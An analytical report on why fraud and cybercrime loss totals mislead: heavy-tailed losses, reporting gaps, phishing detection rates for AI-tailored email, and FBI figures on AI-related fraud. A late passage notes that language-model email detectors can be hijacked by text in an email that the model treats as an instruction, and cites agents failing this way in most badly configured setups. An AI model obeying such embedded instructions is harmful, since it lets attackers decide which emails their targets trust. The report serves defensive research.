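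Investment scams in Singapore became rarer and costlier. Cases fell by 20% in 2025 while losses rose by 5%, so the average loss per case went from about S$47,000 to S$62,000. In the first half of 2026, the average was about 13% higher than a year earlier, and there were 16% fewer cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes how some of these scams work. Criminals post an advert that offers free investment tips in the name of a known organisation, such as the National University of Singapore. People who respond join a chat group where fake mentors give advice and fake members praise it. The advert is open to anyone, and victims select themselves by replying, much as they did with the Nigerian scam emails Herley discussed. Criminals can therefore take more from each victim without tailoring the first message.

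In the first half of 2026 the overall pattern reversed. Cases fell by 14%, but total losses fell faster, and the median loss dropped by 20%. Cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5%. E-commerce scams grew again, partly because scams involving Pokémon trading cards more than doubled, from 279 cases to 605. The national median is a poor guide to how criminals choose their targets, since demand for collectibles can evidently affect it.

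Losses to business email compromise in Singapore fell by 60% in 2025, from S$88.5 million to S$35.3 million, but in the first half of 2026 they were S$57.3 million, almost three times as high as a year earlier. Over the same period, cases rose from 156 to 262 and the average loss rose from about S$125,000 to S$219,000. The police now include "digital manipulation" in their description of the method, alongside faked and hacked email accounts, but they don't say how many cases involved it or whether it caused the increase. With so few cases, a handful of very large transfers could account for much of the rise in losses.

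## How far can a loss total be trusted?

A loss total reflects how much criminals take from each victim, which a count of attacks doesn't. But fraud losses are very unequal, so a few very large cases can dominate the total. In Singapore, a handful of transfers can change the yearly losses to BEC. Loss totals also leave out whatever victims never report.

### A few cases hold much of the money

Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when a few very large ones make up much of the total. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of losses larger than x is (m/x)^α. Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. When α is smaller, the largest losses make up more of the total.

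If α is above 1, the losses over any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold, and the threshold for the largest fraction p of losses is m × p^(−1/α). Multiplying p by the average loss above that threshold, and dividing by the average of all losses, gives the share of the total that the largest fraction holds:

share = p^(1 − 1/α)

At α = 1.2 the exponent is 1/6, so the largest 1% of losses account for 0.01^(1/6), or 46%, of the money, and the largest 0.01% account for 22%.

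Suppose that criminals defraud 100 firms every year without changing their methods or targets, that no firm loses less than $10,000, and that α is always 1.2. In about two years out of three, no loss reaches $1 million, and the total in those years averages $3.6 million. In the other years, at least one loss reaches $1 million. A typical loss of that size is $1.8 million, enough to raise a $3.6 million total by half. About one year in 40 includes a loss of $10 million or more, enough to nearly quadruple that total.

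The median is much steadier, but it can move in the opposite direction from the mean. In another invented example, five firms lose money each year.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000, $90,000 | $2,000, $4,000, $5,000, $6,000, $33,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Mean | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Median | $3,000 | $5,000 |

An analyst with only the total would correctly report that losses had halved, and one with only the median would correctly report that the typical victim lost two thirds more.

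Real BEC losses are also very unequal, though less so than in the Pareto example. Simpson and Moore's *Empirical Analysis of Losses from Business-Email Compromise* covers 4,166 successful thefts that victims reported to the FBI in about nine months of 2017. The median loss was $35,000 and the mean was about $115,000.

| Size of theft | Share of thefts | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | about 19% | about 1% |
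| $10,000 to $100,000 | 60% | 20% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 20% | 47% |
| Over $1 million | 1.4% | 31% |

About 58 thefts made up almost a third of the total. A Pareto distribution with the same ratio of mean to median would put about half the money in those 58 cases. Simpson and Moore tested the Pareto and three other standard distributions, and none fitted.

The total also depends on which payments the banks manage to stop. Criminals tried to steal $1.36 billion in the cases that victims reported, but $881 million of it was blocked. More than two thirds of the blocked money was in 2.2% of the blocked transfers. If a tenth of the blocked money had got through, reported losses would have been 18% higher without any more attacks. Criminals succeeded in taking the money in 77% of cases when the receiving bank was in another country, compared with 56% when it was in the victim's own. A gang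 that opened more foreign accounts could therefore increase the total without getting any better at deceiving people.

### One theft in Hong Kong

In early 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee paid out about HK$200 million, or roughly $25 million. Arup later confirmed the theft.

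A loss the size of Arup's, about £20 million, would have added less than 1% to the business email compromise (BEC) losses that the FBI recorded for 2024. It would have roughly doubled Singapore's BEC total for 2025, which was S$35.3 million. The City of London Police recorded £9.6 million in losses from 956 reports of AI-related fraud in 2025–26. One more report with a loss the size of Arup's would have tripled that total and raised the number of reports by 0.1%.

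Figures for AI-enabled fraud are especially easy for a single large theft to distort, because few victims recognise that AI was used and the totals are therefore small. A year that includes such a theft will appear to show a surge in deepfake fraud, and the next year a collapse. The country where the money is lost also matters. Arup is British, but the payments left from Hong Kong and the police there investigated, so the theft is weak evidence about fraud in Britain.

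### Telling growth from chance

Other kinds of computer crime have produced the same false alarms. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) used 2,253 publicly known data breaches from 2005 to 2015 to test whether breaches in the United States were getting worse. They fitted models in which the typical size and daily number of breaches could change over time, and others in which they could not. Once they penalised the more complicated models, the ones with no change fitted best.

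The security company Symantec reported that the number of exposed records rose by 493% between 2012 and 2013. Correcting the size of one breach from 200 million records to 3.1 million reduced the rise to 282%. Edwards and colleagues simulated thousands of possible histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and a rise that large still appeared in 17.6% of the year-to-year changes.

Heavy tails can just as easily hide a real change. In 2015, breaches at the health insurer Anthem and the dating site Ashley Madison exposed 80 million and 37 million records. Edwards and colleagues found that breaches of those sizes occurred in the same year in only about 1% of simulations, but they could not tell whether the risk had changed or the year was unlucky. A fraud analyst who sees a single year of unusually high losses has the same problem.

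Converting records into money adds another uncertainty. With the same forecast of breaches, the simulations gave losses of $8.9 billion to $179 billion over the following three years at a flat $201 per record. They gave $3.9 billion to $19.9 billion with a formula in which a breach ten times as large costs less than six times as much.

Insurers worry most about events that hurt many companies at once, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They found more than 150 that probably cost less than $1 billion each, along with four that cost more. They ranked the events by the number of companies that filed claims, because claim amounts leave out losses that the policy doesn't cover or that exceed its limit.

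These events fitted a Pareto-type pattern. Events ten times as large were five to seven times as rare, so over the long run each larger class of event would do 1.4 to 2 times as much damage as the class below it. The average loss would then depend mostly on disasters that have not happened yet. Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data about once in 206 years, costing $100 billion to $250 billion.

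In 2017, business email compromise (BEC) thefts over $1 million brought in less money in total than those between $100,000 and $1 million, probably because a fraudster who deceives one clerk can take only what that clerk is able to pay. A BEC total therefore depends less on a few very large losses than a total for all cyber losses does, and forecasts of catastrophic cyber losses are a poor guide to it.

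### When one answer is worth $10 billion

A survey can reach victims who never complained, but it is a bad way to estimate their total losses because a few people lose far more than the rest. In a survey of 1,000 people that represents 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times. Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

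Errors in survey answers don't cancel out, because someone who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but can overstate it by any amount. The problem is worse for rare crimes, because few people in the sample have a real loss to report. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the reported losses could be false. And if victims are five times as likely as others to agree to an interview, the survey will find about five times too many of them.

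The FTC's identity theft surveys show how much two answers can change a loss total. The estimated losses were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. The 2006 survey reached about 5,000 people, and the FTC discarded the answers of two, including one who had claimed $999,999 for stolen intellectual property. Including those answers would have raised the 2006 estimate to $52.9 billion, and losses would have looked almost flat instead of falling by two thirds and then more than tripling. The FTC was probably right to discard them, but similar answers may have been counted in the other two surveys.

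Commercial surveys relied on even fewer people. The research company Gartner surveyed about 4,000 people, of whom roughly 128 said they had fallen for phishing. Florêncio and Herley calculated that, given the inequality Gartner found, the top 1% of those victims, or about one person, accounted for 59% of the estimated loss. Another company's phishing estimate came from about three victims. Florêncio and Herley concluded that nobody should place any faith in the cybercrime surveys of the time.

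They recommend that readers check the ratio of the mean to the median, and reject any survey that does not publish both. They give a ratio of 4.12 for American household wealth, and suggest that a survey with a higher ratio would need an impractically large sample. But 4.12 is the ratio of the mean to the smallest value in their model. The ratio of the mean to the median is about 2.4, so the warning should apply at that lower ratio. The mean-to-median ratio was 3.3 for the BEC thefts of 2017 and about 25 for the imposter scams reported to the FTC in 2025.

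### Victims who say nothing

In England and Wales, reports to Action Fraud, the national reporting service, fall far short of the household survey's estimates and can move in the opposite direction. In the year to March 2025, the survey estimate rose by 31% to 4.2 million frauds, according to the ONS, while offences recorded by Action Fraud fell by 4% to 299,046. That was one recorded offence for every 14 frauds in the survey estimate, compared with about one for every ten the year before.

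Most of the increase in the survey came from misuse of bank and card accounts. When this misuse caused a loss, banks fully refunded the victim in 85% of cases, so victims had little reason to tell the police as well. Victims of other frauds got a full refund less than half the time. The reporting rate can therefore fall because the mix of frauds changes, even if nobody becomes more reluctant to report.

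Refunds also make it unclear what counts as a loss. Across all types of fraud, victims got everything back in 2.1 million of the 3 million cases that involved a loss. The criminals may still have kept the money in those cases, with the bank bearing the cost. If banks refunded more, a total of victims' final losses would fall even if criminals stole as much as before.

To account for unreported losses, the FTC estimated that Americans lost as much as $158.3 billion to fraud in 2023, about 16 times the roughly $10 billion they reported. Such estimates depend heavily on whether people who lose a lot are more likely to report than people who lose a little.

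Suppose that 1,000 people lose $500 each and ten lose $100,000 each, a total of $1.5 million. If 5% of the first group and half of the second report, an agency hears from 55 victims who lost $525,000 between them. The agency might learn from a survey that about 5.4% of all victims report, and divide the reported losses by that share to estimate the total. The result would be $9.6 million, more than six times the true total. If none of the ten largest victims reported, the same method would give $505,000, about a third of the true total.

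### Do firms report more or less?

Companies might not report the costliest tailored attacks because they want to protect their reputations, which would leave those losses out of the statistics. Simpson and Moore accept that some firms may stay silent for this reason, but they expect the effect to be limited because the FBI does not publish victims' names. They also suggest that large, sophisticated companies may be more likely to know where to report. A firm that reports quickly may also get the stolen money frozen, which is a strong incentive when the sum is large. Someone who has lost $50 to a fake online shop has much less to gain from reporting.

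A firm has less incentive to report fraud once it is unlikely to recover the money. If it discovers the fraud a month later, when its real supplier asks for payment, it gains little from a complaint and may have to admit that its controls failed. The tailored attacks that go unnoticed longest would therefore be the least likely to appear in the data, even if firms generally report more often than individuals. This is a guess, since there is no reliable figure for the share of defrauded firms that report.

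Separate surveys of businesses at least show how many are affected. The Home Office's Economic Crime Survey for 2024, which the ONS cites, found that 27% of British businesses with employees had experienced fraud in the previous year. It found that 11% had received fake invoices and 7% had experienced mandate fraud, in which the criminal gets a firm to change the bank details for a payment. Figures from the industry bodies that pass on reports of business fraud cover only those bodies' members.

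Many reports also contain no usable amount. Simpson and Moore had to exclude about a third of the BEC incidents that the FBI shared with them (4,274 of 12,651) because the sums attempted and stolen were both missing or zero. A total counts all of these as zero loss.

### Costs that are not losses

In 2011 the consultancy Detica estimated that cybercrime cost the UK £27 billion a year, £21 billion of it borne by companies, supposedly through espionage and stolen business secrets. Few experts believed the estimate, and the Ministry of Defence asked a group of researchers what was known. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues refused to give a single total. They separated victims' direct losses from indirect losses, such as reduced trust in online banking, and from the cost of defence.

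Defence can cost far more than the crime. Anderson and colleagues found that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. Clayton (2020), a co-author, later summarised the study's figures as about 10 cents per person for purely computer-based crime and about $100 per person for defence.

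A loss total does not include what firms spend on preventing AI-enabled fraud. If firms respond to cloned voices by having two people approve each payment and phoning every supplier back, reported losses may fall while the extra checks take up a great deal of staff time. The lower total would suggest that less money was being stolen, but it would not show that AI had stopped imposing costs on firms.

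The researchers' follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), shows why the size of the economy matters too. Payment fraud more than doubled in value in seven years but fell slightly as a share of all payments, because people were paying for much more by card and online. A fraud total can therefore rise while the share of spending lost to fraud falls.

There is still no agreement on the overall scale of losses. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that cybercrime can cost far more than ordinary theft, since a burglar has to be physically present and a hacker does not. It estimates that American losses could exceed the output of the construction industry. It also criticises widely cited estimates for not explaining how the data were collected, which is a fair complaint whatever the true total is.

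### Statistics that hold up better

The number of losses in each size band is more useful than the total. Almost 900 of the BEC thefts in 2017 were above $100,000. If the underlying risk stayed the same, chance alone would typically move a count of that size by about 3%. The number of thefts over $1 million would typically move by about 13%, and the total amount stolen in them would move by more because their sizes vary widely.

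Bands also show what kind of change has happened. A $50 million rise in total BEC losses could come from about 1,400 extra thefts at the 2017 median of $35,000, or from 19 extra thefts of the average size among those over $1 million. Many more thefts near the median would suggest that criminals were reaching more ordinary firms, as the break-even condition predicts when tailoring gets cheaper. A few more very large thefts would fit a move towards richer targets, but could also be chance.

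A single loss as large as Arup's has little effect on the median, but the median also misses growth in the tail. If every loss in the top 1% doubled, the median would stay the same, while at α = 1.2 the total would rise by 46%. The median is also sensitive to the mix of crimes, as Singapore's trading-card scams showed, so it is worth calculating separately for each type of fraud.

Totals remain useful if the publisher also reports them without the ten largest cases. A rise that disappears when those cases are removed is little evidence of a change for other victims, though the losses are still real. Averaging over several years also helps, but it delays the warning.

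Missing reports are harder to deal with. If reporting falls by the same proportion at every size of loss, the share of cases in each loss band does not change, so comparing shares is safer than comparing counts. If only the victims with the largest losses stop reporting, the shares are wrong too. Researchers can correct for this by surveying victims about how much they lost and whether they reported it, then calculating the reporting rate for each band.

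An ordinary random sample would include too few large losses to give a reliable total. American researchers who measure household wealth have the same problem. In one survey, they interviewed 3,824 households chosen with equal probability and added 438 from two much wealthier groups. Nobody can list in advance the people who will lose large sums to fraud, but a survey of businesses could deliberately include more firms that make large payments.

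## Why can a detection rate stay high while more attacks succeed?

Companies often judge their defences by the detection rate, which is an average over all attacks. Because mass emails far outnumber tailored ones, the rate mostly measures how well the filter stops mass emails. Even a rate above 99% therefore doesn't show that a company is safe.

In an invented example, criminals send a company's staff a million mass emails in one year. The filter catches 99.9% of them, and staff click on 4% of the rest. The next year the criminals send half as many mass emails and add 4,000 tailored ones. The filter catches 5% of the tailored emails, and staff click on 10% of the rest. These click rates are close to those for generic and AI-tailored emails in Czybik's experiment.

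| | Year one | Year two, mass | Year two, tailored | Year two, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 4,000 | 504,000 |
| Caught | 999,000 | 499,500 | 200 | 499,700 |
| Detection rate | 99.9% | 99.9% | 5% | 99.1% |
| Delivered | 1,000 | 500 | 3,800 | 4,300 |
| Clicks | 40 | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The number of attempts halves, the detection rate falls by less than one percentage point, and clicks rise tenfold. Tailored emails make up 0.8% of attempts but 88% of delivered emails and 95% of clicks.

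The loss equation uses 1 − d, the share of attempts that the filter misses, which rises from 0.1% to 0.85%. A security team could truthfully report that detection fell from 99.9% to 99.1%, or that attacks became more than eight times as likely to get through.

More mass mail would make the filter look better. If the criminals had sent a million mass emails in the second year along with the 4,000 tailored ones, the detection rate would have been 99.5%, but staff would have clicked 420 times.

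### What filters look for

*High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of warning sign. Some are malicious in themselves, such as a sender's domain with a bad reputation, a malware attachment, or a link to a known harmful website. Others come from volume, when the same text, sender or link reaches hundreds of people.

Most of these signs depend on repetition. A domain usually gets a bad reputation because somebody noticed earlier emails from it, and lists of harmful links come from earlier attacks. If criminals write a separate message for each person and send only a few from each address, the filter has little to compare each message with.

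Many of the most costly emails also contain no link to scan. Cidon and colleagues examined 3,000 randomly chosen BEC attacks and found that about 60% had no link. Almost half of the attacks asked for a wire transfer, and another 12% only tried to start a conversation. The email that gives the building firm's clerk new bank details for the timber supplier can be a few lines of plain text.

Mail systems can also check whether an email came from the domain it names. This makes it hard to forge the supplier's exact address, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from using the supplier's name with a different address. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) found in *PiMRef* that only 10% of emails in an open phishing collection had a forged sender address.

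AI makes it especially easy to vary an attack's text. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the email filters from Gmail, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint were all substantially less accurate on phishing emails that a language model had rephrased.

### One email in 3,949

In the click experiment, TU Braunschweig's commercial spam filter and threat-management system let the study's emails through. Czybik and colleagues also report that when these systems did examine the emails, they flagged one out of 3,949, or 0.03%, far below the 5% in the invented example.

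The test covered one university's products. The links led to a training page rather than a site that steals passwords, so checking them would have found nothing harmful. Czybik and colleagues don't give separate figures for tailored and generic emails, so the result can't show that tailoring got the emails past the filter.

Czybik and colleagues add that the sender names would have given the campaign away. The model chose a sender for each tailored email from a list of 12 invented people, so each name appeared on an average of about 275 emails. A security team that had recognised one of these emails could have blocked the rest by sender name. Criminals can use more names and domains, but each new domain adds to the cost. The 0.03% figure therefore applies to a filter that receives the emails before anyone has noticed the campaign.

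Liu and colleagues got a similar result in a smaller test at another university. Three volunteers agreed to receive simulated phishing without knowing when it would come, and the university's filter caught 3 of the 87 tailored emails.

### Why filters can't just be stricter

A stricter filter would catch more tailored emails, but it would also block more legitimate ones. Because attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones even when the false-alarm rate is low. Herley's attackers had the same difficulty in picking out a few viable victims.

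Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), explains this with the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, testing a million people finds 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags about 10,000 who are healthy, so a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

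For email, let b be the share of emails that are attacks, d the detection rate, and f the false alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate emails that the filter flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Axelsson applied this to software that searches computer logs for break-ins, assuming that two records in 100,000 came from an attack. If the software wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every attack. Reducing false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless records raises that share to 66%. At that rate, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of real alarms to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the software's usefulness more than missed attacks do, because people who get too many false alarms soon ignore every alarm.

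Cidon and colleagues found almost the same rate of attacks in company email, where fewer than one message in 50,000 was business email compromise (BEC). At that rate, a company with 10,000 employees who each receive 100 emails a day would get fewer than 20 BEC emails a day among a million messages. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate mail would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

### Comparing an email with past emails

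Researchers were working on this problem before language models could write convincing emails. Cidon and colleagues built a detector for Barracuda and trained it on past emails from 1,500 of the company's customers. The detector also learns which addresses each employee normally uses.

The detector first looks for emails that carry an employee's name but an unusual address. This step wrongly flags one email in 6,300, but just 11.7% of its alarms are real attacks, mostly because employees also write from personal addresses. The detector then checks the flagged emails for suspicious links or wording, such as an urgent request. After both steps, 98.2% of the alarms are real attacks, and the false alarm rate is one in 5.3 million emails. The company with a million emails a day would get about 160 false alarms a day from the first step alone, but about one every five days after both.

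In *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) searched almost four years of email records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States for tailored emails that steal passwords. The records covered 370 million messages, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have meant 370,000 false alarms.

Their detector ignored the text of the emails. When someone clicked a link, it checked how often people at the laboratory had visited that website and how familiar the sender was. For emails between colleagues, it checked whether the sender had logged in from an unusual city. It raised alarms for only the most suspicious clicks, with a target of ten alarms a day.

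The detector found 17 of the 19 known attack campaigns, including two successful ones that the laboratory's security staff had not known about. The best of three standard methods found only four with the same number of alarms, and would have needed 91 alarms a day to find 17. Nearly all of the detector's alarms were false, but staff could dismiss most of them in two seconds each by looking at the subject, sender and link. One analyst needed less than 15 minutes to review a month's alarms.

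### Detectors built on language models

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 can detect phishing with over 90% accuracy. But accuracy is not very informative when attacks are rare, because if one email in 50,000 is an attack, a filter that never raises an alarm is 99.998% accurate. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) warns that language models often raise too many false alarms when they judge emails on their own. It proposes showing the model some of the recipient's past legitimate emails and up-to-date information on the reputation of the links.

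Liu and colleagues checked facts instead of style. Their detector, PiMRef, works out whom an email claims to be from, looks up that organisation's real email domains, and raises an alarm if the sender's domain doesn't match and the email asks the recipient to do something. They tested it on 14,672 emails that a language model had written for 681 real researchers, using their public profiles. The emails were never sent. The table compares PiMRef with two widely used free filters, a detector that asks GPT-4 for a verdict, and the more aggressive version of HelpHed, an older machine-learning detector.

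| Detector | Legitimate emails wrongly flagged | Ordinary phishing caught | AI-written tailored emails caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| RSpamd | 3.9% | 50.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 detector | 9.9% | 36.6% | 76.0% |
| HelpHed | 14.6% | 91.5% | 96.3% |
| PiMRef | 1.2% | 91.2% | 86.4% |

The free filters missed almost all of the tailored emails. But the emails never travelled through a real mail server and had no working links, so the filters could not use much of what they normally check. HelpHed caught the most, but only because the emails shared a format. When Liu and colleagues had a language model rearrange the parts of 500 emails, HelpHed's detection rate fell from 96.3% to 1.6%, the GPT-4 detector's from 76.0% to 47.6%, and PiMRef's from 86.4% to 81.0%.

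Results also varied widely between collections of AI-written phishing. The GPT-4 detector caught all 334 emails in one collection but only 142 of 1,000 in another. A vendor's claim that its product detects some percentage of AI-written phishing therefore means little unless the vendor says which emails it tested the product on.

The comparison favours PiMRef because Liu and colleagues, who developed it, chose the tests. PiMRef works only on emails that impersonate a real organisation, and they removed 5,758 emails from their own collection because the organisations in them didn't exist. From another collection of 8,308 emails, they counted only the 2,529 that imitated real organisations. PiMRef doesn't cover a message that names nobody and only asks whether the recipient is available, which is how many business email compromise (BEC) attacks begin.

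PiMRef also wrongly flagged 250 of 90,155 legitimate emails, or 0.28%, in a larger test. At the company with a million emails a day, that rate would produce about 2,800 false alarms daily. Many of the 250 were newsletters that organisations sent through another company's domain, and exempting the ten most frequent senders would have removed 216 of the false alarms in the test.

In the trial with three volunteers, 90% of PiMRef's alarms were correct, which is consistent with 93 attacks among 103 alarms. The researchers had planted 87 of those attacks. Without them, only 6 of 16 alarms would have been correct.

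### The attacks nobody counts

The detection rate that a company calculates for itself leaves out any missed attack that nobody reports.

Suppose the company in the invented example hears about one in ten of the emails its filter missed. In the first year it knows of 100 misses and calculates a detection rate of 99.99%. In the second it knows of 430 and calculates 99.91%. The true rate fell from 99.9% to 99.1%, so the measured fall is about a tenth of the real one. A company that received no reports would calculate 100% in both years. The undercount may be worst for tailored emails, which Francia's participants were less willing to report.

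Even careful research can overstate a detection rate by missing attacks. The 19 campaigns in Ho's study came from the laboratory's incident records and from 15,521 alarms that earlier or alternative versions of the same detector raised and staff reviewed by hand. Any campaign that neither the staff nor any version of the detector noticed is missing from the 19, so the true detection rate may be well below 17 out of 19.

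Cidon's detector caught 96.9% of the BEC emails that the researchers had labelled. The researchers found those emails by searching for messages that fitted their assumptions about how attackers behave, and they acknowledge that the rate leaves out any attack missed by both the search and the detector. As a check, they picked five companies at random from those that had reported missed attacks. Over a month, the detector caught 60 attacks at these companies, and customers reported five that it missed. In two of the five missed attacks, the attacker posed as an outside contact, such as a supplier. The detector looked only for people posing as employees, so it would also have missed the fake timber supplier.

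Liu and colleagues also tested PiMRef on 1,868 real phishing emails from a university's spam feed, and it caught 80.5% of them. But the feed contained only messages that RSpamd had already flagged, so it left out any phishing that RSpamd had missed.

Tests with planted emails avoid the problem because the researchers know how many they sent. The results from Braunschweig and from Liu's three volunteers are therefore more informative about tailored email than a vendor's 99% detection rate, even though the tests were small and the attacks were simulated.

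### Can AI help defenders more?

Defenders can use language models too, and they know things an attacker doesn't. A company can search years of its own emails to see which address its timber supplier normally uses. A tailored email has to make specific claims to be convincing, and each claim gives the defender something to check. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid PiMRef by being vague about who is writing, but a vague email is less believable.

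Checks on behaviour and infrastructure also don't depend on how well an email is written. Ho's detector did not use the text of emails, so better prose would not have directly helped an attacker avoid it. Cidon and colleagues argue that an attacker who tries to look like a familiar sender has to invest more in each company. In the break-even condition, this extra investment raises the cost per message, c, which AI had lowered.

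Defenders can also find some missed attacks later. Cidon's detector has access to mailboxes after delivery, so when the researchers learn about a new kind of attack, they can search for older examples. This doesn't undo a payment, but it would let them count some of the misses they hadn't known about.

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an 11-month study of about 9,000 staff and a detector that identified 98.96% of the AI-written phishing emails. But a detector that recognises AI writing will become less useful as more employees use AI for their ordinary emails. A high detection rate for one study's emails also may not carry over to others, as the GPT-4 detector's results show.

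Better detection of tailored emails would greatly reduce clicks while barely changing the overall detection rate. If the filter in the invented example caught 86.4% of tailored emails instead of 5%, clicks in the second year would fall from 400 to about 74, but the overall detection rate would rise only from 99.1% to 99.8%. To bring clicks back to 40, the filter would have to catch 95% of tailored emails.

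AI detectors also give criminals a new target. Hasan and colleagues found that attackers could exploit language-model detectors, for example by putting text in an email that the model treats as an instruction. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested AI agents that handle email and found that their failure rate depended on their configuration. The rate exceeded 97% in the worst configurations, which the researchers had deliberately searched for. Employees fail about 9–20% of the time in the phishing simulations the paper cites. A company that let a badly configured agent decide which emails to trust could be worse off than one that relied on its staff.

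Hijacked accounts are harder still, because the sender's address is genuine. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, developed a detector for phishing from hijacked employee accounts that raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails sent by employees. But a company can't see the logins or internal mail of its suppliers. If a criminal writes to the clerk from the timber supplier's hijacked account, PiMRef finds no mismatch. Liu and colleagues leave such cases to checks on a sender's past behaviour and to a company's payment procedures, such as phoning the supplier before changing its bank details.

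## How much fraud can be traced to AI?

Official figures on AI-enabled fraud rely mostly on victims noticing that AI was used, which is hard to do with a well-written email. In its first such figures, for 2025, the FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related (2.2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). Investment fraud accounted for 71% of those losses. Business email compromise (BEC), which depends heavily on tailoring, accounted for only 135 AI-related complaints and $30.3 million in losses, or about 0.5% of all BEC complaints and 1% of all BEC losses.

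Because these are the first figures, they can't show whether AI-related fraud is growing. They are also a poor measure of how much of it there is.

### What the label covers

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI in any way. It writes that businesses lost over $30 million to BEC scams "involving AI", but its figures show only that 135 complaints mentioned AI. The criminals may not have used it at all. In copyright and counterfeiting, for example, 63 labelled complaints account for 38% of the losses. Some of these may come from people who accuse an AI company of copying their work, though the FBI doesn't describe the cases.

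| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of the type's complaints | Share of its losses | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | 3.5% | 5.2% | $1,900 | $1,300 |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
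| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| BEC | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% | $12,800 | $1,100 |

The label is most common where victims can see or hear the AI, or where AI is part of the sales pitch. Investment fraudsters use fake videos of celebrities, and some presumably sell trading software they claim runs on AI. The label is rarest in BEC and phishing, where the victim usually sees only text. Criminals might use AI less in those frauds, but it would also be hardest to notice there.

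How often complaints mention AI also seems to depend on the complainant's age. People over 60 mentioned it in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else and 2.7% for children 17 or younger. Older people may be slower to recognise AI, or they may suffer different crimes. Children, for instance, complain mostly about extortion and harassment.

### The complaints that have no type

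The crime types in the FBI's AI tables add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million in losses. The other 8,868 complaints, 40% of the total, and $95 million in losses are missing from this breakdown. That is odd, because an analyst can add the AI label only after choosing a crime type.

Many of the missing complaints probably belong to "No Lead Value", a category that appears in the FBI's figures for one state but not in the national tables. The FBI's *2018 Internet Crime Report* defines it as incomplete complaints that don't allow anyone to determine a crime type. The category contains 11% of complaints in the state table, whose figures match Alabama's, while about a quarter of complaints nationally have no type. If Alabama is typical, "No Lead Value" would explain about half of the national gap in complaints.

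That category can't explain the missing money, because its losses are zero. The FBI's AI tables list 7,623 complaints that also involve cryptocurrency, with losses of $659 million, but its cryptocurrency tables list 8,712 complaints that also involve AI, with losses of $742 million. These should be the same complaints, so the AI tables seem to omit 1,089 of them, with losses of $83 million. That would be most of the missing $95 million. One guess is that analysts had labelled these cases but not yet settled their type when the tables were compiled.

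If the missing complaints had the same mix of types as the rest, the number of AI-related BEC complaints would rise from 135 to about 224, which is still less than 1% of all BEC complaints.

### Why better tailoring leaves less evidence

Someone who pays a ransom after hearing a daughter's cloned voice learns the voice was fake when the real daughter answers her phone. The victim knows that somebody imitated her, and AI is now the obvious explanation. The building firm's clerk also learns of the fraud eventually, but finds out only that the email was false, not who or what wrote it.

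Reports of cloned voices are therefore probably more complete than reports of AI-written emails. Even so, the FBI attributed only a little over $5 million, about 0.6% of AI-related losses, to "distress" scams, in which a criminal pretends to be a relative in trouble.

If nobody mentions AI by mistake, the share of complaints labeled as involving AI equals the share of frauds that use AI multiplied by the share of those in which the victim notices it. The FBI's figure for BEC complaints is 0.5%. That is consistent with criminals using AI in about 5% of BEC frauds if one victim in ten notices, or in about half if one in 100 does.

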